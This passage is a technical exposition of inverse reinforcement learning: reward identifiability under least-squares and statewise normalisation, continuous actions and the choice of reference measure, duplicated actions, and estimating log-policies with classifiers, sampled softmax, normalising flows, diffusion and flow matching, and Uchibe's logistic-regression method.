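The minimum is unique. In the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so averaging c over the next state can't increase its root mean square. The shaping term c − γPc is therefore at least (1 − γ) times as large as c, so two different functions c can't give the same reward. A squared distance has only one minimiser over a set of this kind.

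In the two-state example, the agent spends five sevenths of its time in state x. The least-squares reward in x is 0.366 for staying and −0.902 for moving; in y it is −0.222 for staying and −0.340 for moving.

To see how this compares with a statewise normalisation, consider a small change to c in one state. At the minimum, no such change can reduce the mean square, and working this out gives a condition for each state s:

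Σ_a π(a|s) r(s,a) = γ × (average reward on the step just before the agent arrives in s)

In y, the left-hand side is −0.281. The agent arrives in y equally often by moving from x and by staying in y, so the average reward on the previous step is (−0.902 − 0.222)/2 = −0.562, and half of that is −0.281.

The least-squares choice is thus a linear condition of the form Ar = 0, but in general it is not a statewise normalisation with a target fixed in advance. The average required in one state depends on the rewards in the states that lead to it. (Once the least-squares reward is known, one can of course compute its averages and call them g, but that presupposes the answer.)

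It coincides with a statewise normalisation in two special cases. If γ = 0, the right-hand side vanishes, and the average reward under π is zero in every state. The average is also zero in every state if actions have no effect on the next state, because shaping can then add any function of the state to the reward, and the smallest reward is the one with its average under π removed.

The least-squares criterion depends on the agent's long-run behaviour and the transition law, so the reward it selects can change with the environment even if the agent's preferences stay the same. It would generally assign different rewards to two superintendents with identical preferences if one worked in a flat city and the other in a hilly city. If replacing an engine earned the same known amount in both cities, an anchor on replacement would give both superintendents the same reward.

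## What changes when actions are continuous?

A driver can turn the wheel to any angle in a continuous range, so the probability of any exact angle is zero. The formula for compatible rewards starts from log π(a|s), which would then be minus infinity, so π(a|s) must be a density instead of a probability. With this change, most of the theory still holds, but a single anchor action no longer works without a further assumption, and the recovered reward depends on how the analyst measures volume.

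### Densities and the reference measure

Suppose the wheel turns from −30 to 30 degrees and the driver chooses angles uniformly over that range. The density is 1/60 per degree, so the probability of an angle between 10 and 12 degrees is 2/60. A density is defined relative to a reference measure λ, which assigns a size λ(B) to each set B of actions. Here λ(B) is the length of B in degrees, so the density is per degree and the whole action set A has size 60.

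From here on, π(a|s) is a density with respect to λ, and the probability of a set B is the integral of π(a|s) over B. The value function and the policy become

V(s) = τ log ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/τ) λ(da)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ)

The integral inside the logarithm is the partition function, which makes the density integrate to one. The earlier formulas are the special case in which the action set is finite and λ counts actions, so the integral is a sum and the density is an ordinary probability.

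Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive these equations from the same maximisation as in the finite case, using the entropy −∫ π log π dλ and a general result from Donsker and Varadhan (1976). They define the entropy of a policy without a density as minus infinity. A driver who held the wheel at exactly 0 degrees one time in ten would have such a policy. An agent who values entropy measured with respect to length therefore never puts positive probability on a single angle.

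Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, so entropy can be negative when actions are continuous. If the driver chooses evenly within a range of half a degree, the density is 2 and the entropy is −0.69. The log-policy can also be positive, and the value of a state can be lower than its largest Q-value.

The measure λ also describes how an indifferent agent would behave. When all actions have the same Q-value, the softmax density is constant, and the agent picks an action from B with probability λ(B)/λ(A).

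### The identification theorem

An appendix to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends statewise normalisation, with its weights μ and target g, to continuous actions. Besides a discount factor below one and some technical conditions on the transition law, the theorem assumes that

- λ(A), the total volume of the action set, is finite;
- the behaviour policy has a strictly positive density, and its logarithm u is bounded;
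- g is bounded;
- λ dominates μ, meaning that μ gives no weight to any set of actions with zero volume.

Then exactly one bounded reward satisfies the normalisation and produces the observed policy, apart from changes on sets of actions with zero volume in each state. It is

r(s,a) = u(s,a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′) | s,a]

where c is the only bounded solution of

c(s) = g(s) − ∫ u(s,a) μ(da|s) + γ ∫ E[c(s′) | s,a] μ(da|s)

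This is the equation from the finite case with integrals in place of sums, and the same series solves it. (The appendix expresses the solution through a Q-function whose average under μ is −c.)

The assumption about u restricts both the action space and the policy. If the density is at least m > 0 everywhere, the total probability, which is 1, is at least m times λ(A), so λ(A) is at most 1/m. A bounded log-density therefore implies that the action space has finite volume. It also excludes a driver whose density falls to zero as the wheel approaches its stop, because log π then has no lower bound.

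Uniqueness requires domination, which means that μ gives no weight to any set with zero volume. Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour give the same density except perhaps on such a set. The proof averages the resulting equation with the weights μ, and without domination the exceptions might not drop out of that average.

### Why a single anchor action fails

An anchor at exactly 0 degrees breaks the last assumption because it puts all of μ's weight on a set with zero volume. It also fails to select a reward. Any compatible reward, with any c, can be set to zero at exactly 0 degrees in each state and left unchanged at every other angle. Like the driver's bonus for an angle of exactly 10 degrees, this edit changes neither the behaviour nor the state values. The edited reward is therefore still compatible and satisfies r(s,0) = 0, so the anchor doesn't rule out any c. In a finite action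 set, the same edit would change the agent's behaviour, because the anchor action has positive probability there.

When a driver's steering angle follows a continuous density, the driver almost never steers at exactly 0 degrees, so a sample contains no record of what happens after that anchor action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that, for this reason, regression on the anchor's own transitions doesn't extend directly to continuous actions.

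One remedy is to spread the anchor over a narrow range, for example by making μ uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 degrees. This μ has a density, so the theorem applies, and the reward for nearly straight steering must now average zero. The range can be arbitrarily narrow, but a narrower one contains fewer observations. If 10,000 observations are spread evenly over 60 degrees, about 167 fall into the one-degree range and about 17 into one a tenth as wide.

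A wider range can also introduce error if the analyst's belief is really about the reward at exactly 0 degrees. Suppose the reward changes by at most 0.1 per degree near the anchor. The average distance from the centre of the range is 0.25 degrees, so the average reward differs from the reward at 0 by at most 0.025. This difference acts like an error in g, which can grow by a factor of up to 19 when γ = 0.9, so a recovered reward could be wrong by up to 0.475.

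The other remedy is to assume continuity. If the reward, the log-density and the expected value of the next state all vary continuously with the angle, then the edit described above is no longer allowed, because it would create a jump. The reward at 0 degrees is the limit of the rewards nearby, so the equation for c holds at the anchor itself:

c(s) = g(s) − u(s,0) + γ E[c(s′) | s,0]

This has one bounded solution, as in the finite case. Whether the expected next value is continuous depends partly on the environment. If random disturbances spread out the car's next position, continuity is plausible even if c has jumps.

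The assumption that the reward is continuous can fail at the action that is the most natural anchor. Even a 0.1 mg dose of a drug requires an injection, which a patient who takes none avoids, so the reward may well jump at a dose of zero. The reward for a tiny dose would then be a poor approximation of the reward for no treatment.

But doctors also often choose a dose of exactly zero, and a better λ can represent this. Suppose a doctor gives no drug to 40 percent of patients and varies the dose for the rest. Let λ be length in milligrams plus a mass of one at zero. The density at zero is the probability 0.4, and its logarithm is −0.92. The set containing only the zero dose now has positive volume under λ, so λ dominates an anchor there and the theorem applies without assuming continuity in the dose.

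However, the mass of one is arbitrary. If it were 10, the density at zero would be 0.04 and the log-policy there would be 2.30 lower, while the log-policy at every other dose would be unchanged.

### The reference measure changes the reward

The same thing happens whenever the analyst reweights λ. Let the new measure be h(a) times the old one, for some positive function h. The probabilities of sets are facts about the agent and don't change, so the density must be divided by h(a) to compensate. With τ = 1, every compatible reward changes as follows:

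new r(s,a) = old r(s,a) − log h(a)

Suppose a doctor prescribes doses between 1 and 100 mg, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so doses from 1 to 10 mg are as common as doses from 10 to 100 mg. For simplicity, assume that the dose doesn't affect the patient's next state. One analyst calculates the density per milligram. At dose x it is 1/(4.61x), so the log-density is −log x − 1.53, and 100 mg has a reward 4.61 lower than 1 mg. Another analyst calculates the density per unit of log-dose, which is constant, so all doses have the same reward.

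From the same prescriptions, the first analyst would conclude that the doctor dislikes high doses, and the second that the doctor doesn't care about the dose. When there are finitely many actions, behaviour determines the difference in reward between two actions with identical consequences, but when actions are continuous it does so only once λ is fixed.

A normalisation only selects the shaping function, so it can't settle the disagreement. Shaping adds the same discounted total to every plan that starts in a given state. Under a reward of −log h(a), an agent who always takes action a collects a discounted total of −log h(a)/(1 − γ). Shaping would make this total the same for every action, so −log h(a) is a shaping term only if h is constant.

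#### Units and scales

Ordinary changes of unit are harmless. Measuring the steering angle in radians instead of degrees multiplies every density by 57.3 and raises every log-density by 4.05. Adding 4.05 to all rewards is shaping by a constant, and any statewise normalisation removes it.

*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) makes the same distinction for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The controller draws a number from a normal distribution and then squashes it into the range from 0 to 1. Stretching or shifting the final range only adds a constant to the entropy, but squashing matters more because it makes the entropy depend on the mean of the normal distribution. A bonus for the entropy before squashing doesn't directly affect the mean, whereas a bonus for the entropy after squashing pulls the mean towards the middle of the range. Two agents with the same reward and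 temperature can therefore behave differently if entropy is measured before squashing for one and after squashing for the other.

An analyst can still change the scale safely. *From Physics to Statistics* (2026) states the general rule that a change of variables alters the entropy of a continuous variable, but not its entropy relative to a prior measure. An analyst who relabels doses by their logarithms and converts λ to match therefore gets the same rewards. The rewards can change if the analyst instead uses ordinary length on the new scale.

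Even a change of unit, which adds a constant per step, favours some plans over others if the agent's decisions determine how long the problem lasts. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) points out that algorithms that adjust the temperature to reach a fixed entropy are also sensitive to units. A common rule sets the target entropy to −1 for a one-dimensional action. If the action ranges from −0.005 to 0.005, the highest possible entropy is log 0.01, or −4.6, so the agent can never reach the target and the temperature grows without limit.

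#### What λ means in the shock model

In the economic account, giving every angle in a continuum its own independent private shock would not work, because the largest of infinitely many Gumbel shocks is not finite. The Gumbel process, which *A* Sampling* (2014) uses to draw random samples, assigns shocks to regions instead. The largest shock in a region B has a Gumbel distribution with location parameter log λ(B), where λ(B) is the region's size, so doubling the size raises the parameter by 0.69. If the actions differ only in their shocks, the probability that the largest shock overall falls in B is proportional to λ(B).

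The two analysts of the doctor's prescriptions can therefore describe their disagreement as one about the doctor's unobserved reasons. The analyst who measures in milligrams assumes there are as many such reasons for choosing a dose between 90 and 91 mg as for choosing one between 1 and 2 mg. The analyst who uses a logarithmic scale assumes there are as many for a dose between 50 and 100 mg as for one between 1 and 2 mg. I find the logarithmic assumption more natural for drugs, but the prescriptions can't confirm it, because for each λ there is a reward that fits them perfectly.

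As an extreme example, an analyst could take the agent's own policy as λ in a problem with one state. The policy's density with respect to λ would then be one everywhere, and its logarithm zero. A reward of zero for every action would therefore explain the behaviour, because the reference measure would already reflect all the agent's apparent preferences.

### One action recorded as ten

Finite action sets have the same problem, though less visibly, because counting actions is also a choice of λ. Suppose the bus company's records list ten mechanics who can replace an engine, and Zurcher doesn't care which one does it. If the analyst treats replacement by each mechanic as a separate action, each of these actions has a tenth of the probability of "replace". Each one's log-probability is therefore log 10 ≈ 2.30 lower than that of "replace", while the log-probability of "maintain" stays the same.

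In Rust's model, this would raise the estimated replacement cost from 9.76 to 12.06 without any change in Zurcher's decisions. If a replacement costs $8,062, one unit of reward is worth $826 under the first estimate and $668 under the second, so the dollar estimate of every operating cost would be 19 percent too low.

Here, splitting an action changes the log-policy before the analyst has chosen any normalisation, whereas under the equally weighted normalisation it changed the weights μ.

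Whether the ten actions should count separately depends on the shocks. If Zurcher had ten independent private reasons for replacing the engine, one for each mechanic, the largest of the ten shocks would have a location log 10 higher than a single shock, and he would replace engines more often with ten mechanics than with one. If he has one reason for replacing the engine and picks a mechanic from a rota, the model with ten independent shocks is wrong. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. If a bus company paints half its buses a different colour, softmax choice with independent shocks implies that some commuters will switch to the bus from other forms of transport.

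Duplicates also distort the rewards of actions that lead to them. Mohammadpour and colleagues give an example in which an agent can finish directly or move to a second state, from which n equivalent actions finish. All paths earn the same reward, but the second state has a value of τ log n because of the entropy of the choice there. Without discounting, the agent therefore finishes directly with probability only 1/(n + 1). The same effect changes the rewards inferred from behaviour. If n = 10, τ = 1 and the observed agent takes each of the two first actions half the time, an analyst who assigns zero reward to the actions in the second state must give finishing directly a reward 2.30 higher than moving to that state, to offset the value of the ten actions there.

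In another of their examples, an agent can leave a state or take one of n loops back to it, and every step has a reward of −1. With τ = 1 and no discounting, the agent leaves with probability 0.26 at each step when there are two loops. With three loops, the entropy bonus outweighs the penalty for each step and the value is infinite. Discounting makes an infinite value less likely, but the agent is still drawn to states with many actions. In a simulation with γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.4, an agent that received −1 per step until it reached the far corner of a grid took a very long time to get there once the grid had more than six dimensions.

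Mohammadpour and colleagues propose dividing the temperature in each state by the largest possible entropy there, which is the logarithm of the number of actions. With this change, the agent in the first example finishes directly with probability one third for any n. This stops the number of actions from changing the balance between reward and entropy, but duplicate actions are still counted separately, so ten mechanics would count as ten actions in the comparison with "maintain".

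Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, address duplicate actions directly. They reward the entropy of the next state instead of the entropy of the action, so several actions with the same effect don't earn extra entropy. An analyst could apply the same idea to records by merging actions that lead to the same next states. That would be right for the mechanics but wrong for two suppliers who sell the same engine at different prices, because the rewards differ even though the next states are the same.

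Cutting a continuous action into bins doesn't avoid the choice of λ either. If an analyst sorts the doctor's doses into "1 to 10 mg" and "10 to 100 mg", both bins get the same reward because the doctor uses them equally often. If the analyst instead uses ten bins of equal width in milligrams, the lowest bin has a probability of 0.52 and the highest 0.023, so the lowest bin's reward is 3.13 higher.

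### A worked example: steering towards the centre of a lane

Cao and colleagues work out the compatible rewards for a class of problems in which everything is linear, quadratic or normal. Kalman's 1964 question about control systems inspired it. A simple member of the class is a driver who tries to keep a car in the middle of a lane. The state s is the distance from the centre, with a sign for left or right, and the action a is a sideways correction. The next state is

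s′ = s + a + noise

where the noise has mean zero and a fixed variance. Let γ = 0.5 and τ = 1, and let λ be ordinary length. The observed driver's corrections are normally distributed with mean −0.5s and variance 1, so on average the driver removes half of the deviation at each step.

Up to a constant, the log-density is

log π(a|s) = −½(a + 0.5s)² = −0.125s² − 0.5sa − 0.5a²

Now suppose that the value function is quadratic, c(s) = bs², with an unknown number b. The expected square of the next state is (s + a)² plus the variance of the noise. The shaping term is therefore

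bs² − 0.5b(s + a)² = 0.5bs² − bsa − 0.5ba²

again up to a constant. Adding this to the log-density gives the compatible rewards:

r(s,a) = (−0.125 + 0.5b)s² − (0.5 + b)sa − (0.5 + 0.5b)a²

Changing b changes the reward without changing the driver's behaviour. A linear term b₁s in the value function would add 0.5b₁(s − a), but each condition in the table sets b₁ to zero. (Cao and colleagues' printed formula has a plus sign in the linear coefficient of s where the derivation gives a minus.)

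| Condition | b | Reward, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| no terms in sa or a alone | −0.5 | −0.375s² − 0.25a² |
| average 0, weights π | 0 | −0.125s² − 0.5sa − 0.5a² |
| r(s,0) = 0 | 0.25 | −0.75sa − 0.625a² |

The first reward is one an engineer might write, with one penalty for being off-centre and another for steering. The condition μ = π with g = 0 gives the log-density plus a constant. It requires b = 0 because averaging the reward over the driver's own corrections cancels the terms without b, apart from constants, and leaves 0.875bs², which is zero in every state only if b is zero.

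The anchor r(s,0) = 0 requires −0.125 + 0.5b = 0, so b = 0.25. This point anchor works here because the reward is restricted to quadratics, which are continuous. Spreading the anchor over a normal distribution around zero, however narrow, also gives b = 0.25, because the spread only adds a constant.

The three rewards imply different reasons for steering. Suppose the car is 2 units off-centre. Compared with no correction, a correction of −1 has an immediate reward 0.25 lower under the first reward, 0.5 higher under the second and 0.875 higher under the third. The driver therefore steers back to be closer to the centre later under the first reward, while steering back is rewarding in itself under the other two. Choosing b requires information beyond this driver's record, such as the behaviour of a second driver with the same reward and a different discount factor.

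Changing the reference measure can remove the penalty on steering from the reward. If we replace length with a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2, −log h(a) is a²/4 plus a constant, which cancels the term −0.25a² in the first reward and leaves −0.375s². The driver's behaviour is the same under both descriptions, but an analyst who uses length concludes that the driver dislikes large corrections, while one who uses the normal measure concludes that the driver is indifferent to their size but makes small ones by default.

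This example does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because the log-density falls without limit as the correction moves away from its mean, and the real line has infinite volume when measured by ordinary length. Using the normal reference measure makes the volume finite, but the log-density is still unbounded.

Cao and colleagues assume that the agent can't obtain an infinite expected reward, which restricts b in this example. For b below −0.875, the driver could collect unlimited reward by steering ever further from the centre. At b = −0.875, the reward is −(a − 3s)²/16 and the soft Bellman equation has two quadratic solutions. One gives the observed policy, while the other has a constant value function and gives a better policy, with mean 3s. So the formula gives compatible rewards only for b above −0.875.

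A statewise normalisation can also fail. Suppose the anchor is a = 0.414s, a correction in the wrong direction. Apart from the noise, s² then doubles on average at each step, while discounting halves its weight. These effects cancel, so the reward at the anchor is −0.418s² plus a constant whatever the value of b, and no choice of b makes it zero in every state. This failure can't happen with bounded functions, because discounting always shrinks the future term. If the car's position and the size of a correction had hard limits, the theorem would apply again, although the rewards might no longer be exactly quadratic.

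## How is the policy estimated when there are many actions or a continuum?

To recover a reward, the analyst must first estimate the log-policy u(s,a). Counting how often each action is chosen is enough for Zurcher's two choices, but thousands of products or a continuous steering angle require a model that generalises across states or actions.

### Policy estimation as classification

With finitely many actions, estimating the policy is a classification problem in which the state is the input and the agent's action is the label. A neural network typically computes a score f(s,a) for each action, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities π̂(a|s). Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log π̂(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs.

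On average, the cross-entropy equals the entropy of the agent's policy plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π to π̂. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, and the divergence is zero only when π̂ = π. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the cross-entropy therefore recovers the agent's policy. Belomestny and colleagues add a penalty for complex models, and their analysis allows for the dependence between neighbouring records in one long trajectory.

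The classifier must output probabilities. A margin-based classifier, which only separates the best action from the rest, is not enough here.

### Rare actions and calibration

Suppose Zurcher replaces a fairly new engine in one month out of 1,000, and a classifier estimates the probability as 2 in 1,000. Its top choice, maintenance, is right 99.9 percent of the time, and its cross-entropy is only 0.0003 above the minimum. But its log-probability for replacement is too high by log 2, or 0.69. If replacement is the anchor, the estimated reward for maintenance at that mileage is therefore 0.69 too low, before counting any effects of errors at other mileages.

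Checking a small probability takes a lot of data. In 10,000 visits to similar states, an action with probability 0.001 occurs about ten times, so the observed frequency has a sampling error of roughly a third of the true probability.

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives an action a probability of 0.01, the agent takes that action 1 percent of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident. If a network's scores are 1.5 times too large, so are the estimated differences between Q-values. A common fix is to divide all scores by one constant, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy on held-out data. Calibration alone doesn't make a policy estimate good, because a classifier that ignores the state and always reports the overall frequency of each action is perfectly calibrated.

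A simulation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows how much the policy estimate can affect the recovered reward. The agent had five actions, and the training data were 1,000 trajectories of ten steps. Cross-entropy on new data was 1.546 for behavioural cloning and 1.608 for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to be indistinguishable from the agent's. With the same neural network for the later regression stage, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.37 using the behavioural cloning estimate and 0.63 using the adversarial one.

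Giving all five actions equal probability would score log 5, or 1.609, so by this measure the adversarial estimate was barely better than a uniform guess. Yet the rewards computed from it had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ones, whereas a uniform policy would have led to a reward of zero for every action. The estimate evidently contained information about the agent's preferences, and poor calibration would explain its bad score. With boosted trees instead of the neural network in the regression stage, both policy estimates led to an error of 1.07, so a better policy estimate doesn't help much if a later step is the main source of error.

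#### Clipping

The logarithm of a probability estimate close to zero is a large negative number, and small changes in the estimate change the logarithm a lot. Analysts therefore often clip the estimates to a fixed range. The same simulation raised every probability below 0.01 to 0.01, lowered any above 0.99 to 0.99, and rescaled the results to sum to one.

Clipping limits the damage from bad estimates but also changes good ones. If the true probability is 0.0001, a floor of 0.01 raises its logarithm by 4.61. The floor also has to fall as the number of actions grows. Suppose an agent takes one of 1,000 actions half the time and the others equally often. The log-probability of the most common action is 6.9 higher than that of any other, but after clipping at 0.01 the gap is only 3.9.

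### Thousands of actions

The softmax needs the scores of all actions at every training step, which becomes expensive for a shop with 10,000 products. Sampled softmax uses a small random set of candidates instead:

1. For each recorded purchase, draw 100 products from a proposal distribution q, for example in proportion to overall sales.
2. Compute the scores of these products and of the one bought, and subtract log q(b) from the score of each candidate b.
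3. Apply the softmax to the candidates alone, and adjust the model to raise the share of the product bought.

Exactly one candidate comes from the shopper and the others come from q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate b is the shopper's choice is proportional to π(b|s)/q(b). Training therefore moves the corrected scores towards the logarithm of this ratio plus k(s), an unknown term shared by all actions in the state, and so moves f(s,b) towards log π(b|s) + k(s). Without the correction in step 2, f(s,b) would approach log π(b|s) − log q(b) + k(s), which would make popular products look less attractive than they are.

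*Correcting the LogQ Correction* (2025) points out a flaw in this procedure. The purchased product is always among the candidates, but the correction treats it as a draw from q, so the training steps differ from those of the full softmax. The paper proposes removing the purchased product from the denominator and multiplying the loss by one minus the model's current probability for that product. By the Bayes argument, the standard version still has the right optimum if the model can represent π, so the flaw should matter most for models that can't.

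Noise-contrastive estimation replaces the choice among candidates with a series of yes-or-no decisions:

1. For each recorded action, draw n noise actions from q.
2. For every action, real or noise, predict whether it came from the agent, using f(s,a) − log(n q(a)) as the log-odds.
3. Adjust f to minimise the cross-entropy of these predictions.

The true odds are π(a|s) to n q(a), so the best f(s,a) is log π(a|s). For example, if π(a|s) = 0.02, q(a) = 0.01 and n = 5, then 2 in 7 appearances of the action come from the agent. Here adding a shift k(s) to f(s,a) would change the predicted odds, so the method yields normalised log-probabilities with unlimited data. With finite data, the fitted probabilities sum to one only approximately. The same procedure works for continuous actions if q is a density.

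Sampling reduces the computation needed for training but adds no information about products that hardly anyone buys. To score those products, the model can use features of the action, such as price, brand and size, together with the state. A product that never appears in the data then gets a score based on similar products. As with Rust's cost curve, the result depends on the assumed form of the model. Two products with identical features get identical probabilities, even if shoppers prefer one to the other. Whether the scores are normalised depends on the loss used to train them; the ordinary and sampled softmax leave k(s) free.

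### Restoring the missing state term

Differences between scores within a state are enough, because the probabilities must add up to one:

log π(a|s) = f(s,a) − log Σ_b exp(f(s,b))

Adding k(s) to every score raises both terms on the right by k(s), so k(s) cancels. The sum covers all actions, but the analyst needs to compute it only once per recorded state, after training. If that still takes too much computation, the analyst can approximate the sum with a weighted random sample of actions.

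Skipping this step gives wrong rewards. In the two-state example, suppose the scores equal the log-probabilities, except that both scores in x are higher by 1, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. With "move" as the anchor, the correct rewards for staying are 1.081 in x and 0.305 in y. Using the raw scores as the log-policy gives 1.414 and −0.028, so the reward in y has the wrong sign. The extra term k(s) is not shaping, because shaping would also subtract γ times the expected k of the next state.

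### Continuous actions

Many models that produce realistic continuous actions don't readily give the density of a particular action.

| Model | Log-density | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bins | exact for the binned model | too many bins in high dimensions |
| Gaussian mixture | exact | number and width of components |
| Normalising flow | exact | only invertible maps allowed |
| Diffusion | lower bound, or by solving an equation | the bound can be loose |
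| Flow matching | by solving an equation | small errors in the flow can distort it |

Dividing a continuous action into bins turns density estimation into classification. The log-density is the log-probability of the bin minus the logarithm of its width. A robot arm with six joints and 20 bins per joint has 64 million combinations of bins. Instead of classifying over all of them, a model can predict one joint at a time, given the joints before it. The log-density of the whole action is then the sum of the six log-densities.

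A single Gaussian is simple, but it can be badly wrong when the policy has more than one peak. Suppose a driver avoids an obstacle by steering left or right equally often, with corrections centred on −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 around each. The true log-density of going straight ahead is 7.3 lower than that of steering by 2 in either direction. Under the best-fitting single Gaussian, which is centred on zero, it is 0.47 higher. If the choice had no later consequences, an analyst using this fit would wrongly conclude that the driver prefers hitting the obstacle to avoiding it.

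A mixture of two Gaussians fits this driver exactly. However, mixtures have trouble with repeated values. If a doctor often prescribes exactly 50 mg, one component can shrink onto that dose, and its density there grows without limit. Setting a minimum width prevents this, but halving that minimum adds 0.69 to the log-density at 50 mg. A better fix is to give that dose its own mass in the reference measure.

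#### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is an invertible map F that turns an action into a point z with a simple distribution, such as a standard normal with density p₀. The change-of-variables formula gives the density exactly:

log π(a|s) = log p₀(F(a)) + log |det ∂F/∂a|

The last term accounts for how much the map stretches or compresses volume. Ghugare and Eysenbach (2025), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control*, use layers that make this term easy to compute. Each layer splits the action's coordinates into two halves, then shifts and rescales the second half by amounts that depend on the first half and the state. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors, plus a similar term from a linear step that mixes the coordinates.

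In their imitation experiments, flows were competitive with diffusion policies while using a sixth of the parameters. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Bi-manual Visuomotor Policy* (2025) reports that flows matched or beat diffusion policies on two-armed robot tasks. These comparisons measure how well the robots performed, not whether the log-densities were accurate, although having an exact formula for the log-densities at least removes one source of error.

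#### Diffusion and flow matching

A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action remains. Many sequences of steps can end in the same action, and the action's density combines the contributions of all of them. *π_RL* (2025), a method for fine-tuning robot policies that generate actions in a similar way, therefore uses the joint probability of the whole sequence. That works for fine-tuning, but reward recovery needs the density of the final action.

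Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared several models on a two-dimensional mixture with four peaks and a known density. The single Gaussian peaked in the middle, where the true density is almost zero. The diffusion model, with 50 steps, produced realistic samples, but the lower bound on its log-density hardly separated the four peaks. A flow-matching model did well at both sampling and density estimation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to diffusion because Chae and colleagues used only the bound, while Ghugare and Eysenbach list the exact likelihood as available by solving a differential equation.

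A flow-matching policy moves a random point z along a learned velocity field v until it becomes an action at time 1. To compute a density, the analyst runs the motion backwards from the action to find z, and then uses

log π(a|s) = log p₀(z) − ∫₀¹ div v dt

The divergence, div v, measures how quickly neighbouring points spread apart along the path. Computing it exactly is slow for actions with many dimensions, so *Carré du champ flow matching* (2025) estimates it with random vectors. Some robot policies output 50 steps for six joints at once, which is 300 numbers. The density then covers the whole sequence rather than the next action alone, so the analyst must treat the sequence as one action or integrate out the later steps.

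Training fits v but not its divergence. If the learned v has an error of 0.01 sin(100a), the velocity is never off by more than 0.01, but the divergence can be off by 1, and so can the log-density. In *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence*, Huang, Transue and colleagues (2025) found a large gap between the true and learned densities on a one-dimensional mixture. They prove that a loss which includes the divergence error bounds the distance between the two distributions. Adding this loss to the usual one improved likelihood estimates on their benchmarks.

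*Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) reports log-densities close to the true values on a mixture with six peaks, using only two steps and a second network for the divergence. However, the training used the target's log-density as the reward, and an analyst with only demonstrations doesn't have that log-density.

### Good actions without a good density

The true density is unknown for real demonstrations, so analysts must rely on held-out data. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained robot policies on 12 to 200 demonstrations of picking up a ball and tested them on 25 others. For a diffusion policy and a flow-matching policy, the held-out loss rose two- to five-fold during training, while the error of the actions they produced stayed about level or fell by up to 29 percent.

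Cowling's explanation is that the networks increasingly memorise the training actions, so they reconstruct unfamiliar actions worse while the actions they output fit the situation better. For diffusion models, the loss is closely related to a lower bound on the log-density, so its rise suggests that the densities of new actions may get worse even as imitation improves. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended all these runs after a tenth of the planned training, when the action error was up to 41 percent higher than at the end. The best stopping point for a robot may therefore be a poor one for reward recovery. However, the evidence comes from one task on one robot arm, and Cowling did not compute log-densities.

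An analyst can guard against memorisation by choosing the model with the best held-out log-density. Fitting the policy on one part of the data and evaluating u on another also helps, because a model that has memorised an action gives it far too high a density.

### Density ratios by logistic regression

*Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression* (Uchibe, 2017) recovers the reward without estimating the policy. It trains a classifier to separate the agent's transitions from baseline ones, much as in noise-contrastive estimation, and the reward and value function are parts of the classifier.

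The method assumes a linearly solvable Markov decision process, in which the agent chooses the distribution p(s′|s) of the next state directly. The baseline b(s′|s) describes what happens otherwise, for example under random actions. The agent receives a reward R(s) that depends only on the state, and pays a cost equal to the KL divergence of p from b. With the scale set to 1,

V(s) = R(s) + max over p of ∫ p(s′|s) [γV(s′) − log(p(s′|s)/b(s′|s))] ds′

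This is the same kind of maximisation that led to the softmax rule. The best p is proportional to b(s′|s) exp(γV(s′)), and the constant that makes it integrate to one is exp(V(s) − R(s)). Taking logarithms gives

log(p(s′|s)/b(s′|s)) = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The estimation then takes four steps:

1. Collect pairs (s, s′) from the agent and from the baseline, and label them by source.
2. Train a classifier on the states s alone. Its log-odds d(s) show how much more common each state is in the agent's data.
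3. Train a second classifier on the pairs, with log-odds d(s) + R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where R and V are neural networks.
4. Read the reward and the value function from the two networks.

If both data sets contain the same states equally often, the analyst can skip step 2. The method doesn't use actions, so it works unchanged when they are continuous. It also never solves a reinforcement learning problem during estimation.

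Only V(s′) depends on the next state, so comparing transitions from the same state reveals differences in V, from which R can be recovered. If the sets of next states overlap enough to link all states, V and R are determined except for a free constant k, which adds k to V and (1 − γ)k to R. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state therefore replaces a normalisation.

Behaviour can contradict this assumption. In the two-state example with random actions as the baseline, the transitions out of x require V(x) − V(y) = 2.773, while those out of y require V(x) = V(y). No R and V satisfy both, and logistic regression would return a compromise. The assumption that the agent directly controls the next state is also strong when chance matters, because the agent can't choose how chance events turn out.

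Uchibe tested the method on six Atari games, using 1.5 million frames of human play. For the baseline, Uchibe tried a random action in each recorded state. In all six games, a new agent learned fastest when it used the game's own reward and started from the estimated value function. Agents trained on the estimated reward ended up worse than those trained on the game's reward, though those that also started from the estimated value function slightly beat the human players in two games.

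Using the estimated reward and value function together gave the fastest learning and the highest win rate on the board game Reversi, with 100,000 transitions in each data set. Estimation took 4.5 hours, compared with 38.5 hours for a maximum-entropy method that repeatedly solves for the best policy. Uchibe did not compare the recovered rewards with the original ones, on the grounds that rewards are not unique. The experiments therefore support using the method to speed up learning, but provide little evidence of how accurately it recovers rewards.

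Uchibe says that a major limitation is that the results depend strongly on the baseline data. The baseline has the same role as the reference measure λ for continuous actions, since the classifier measures the agent's behaviour relative to the baseline.

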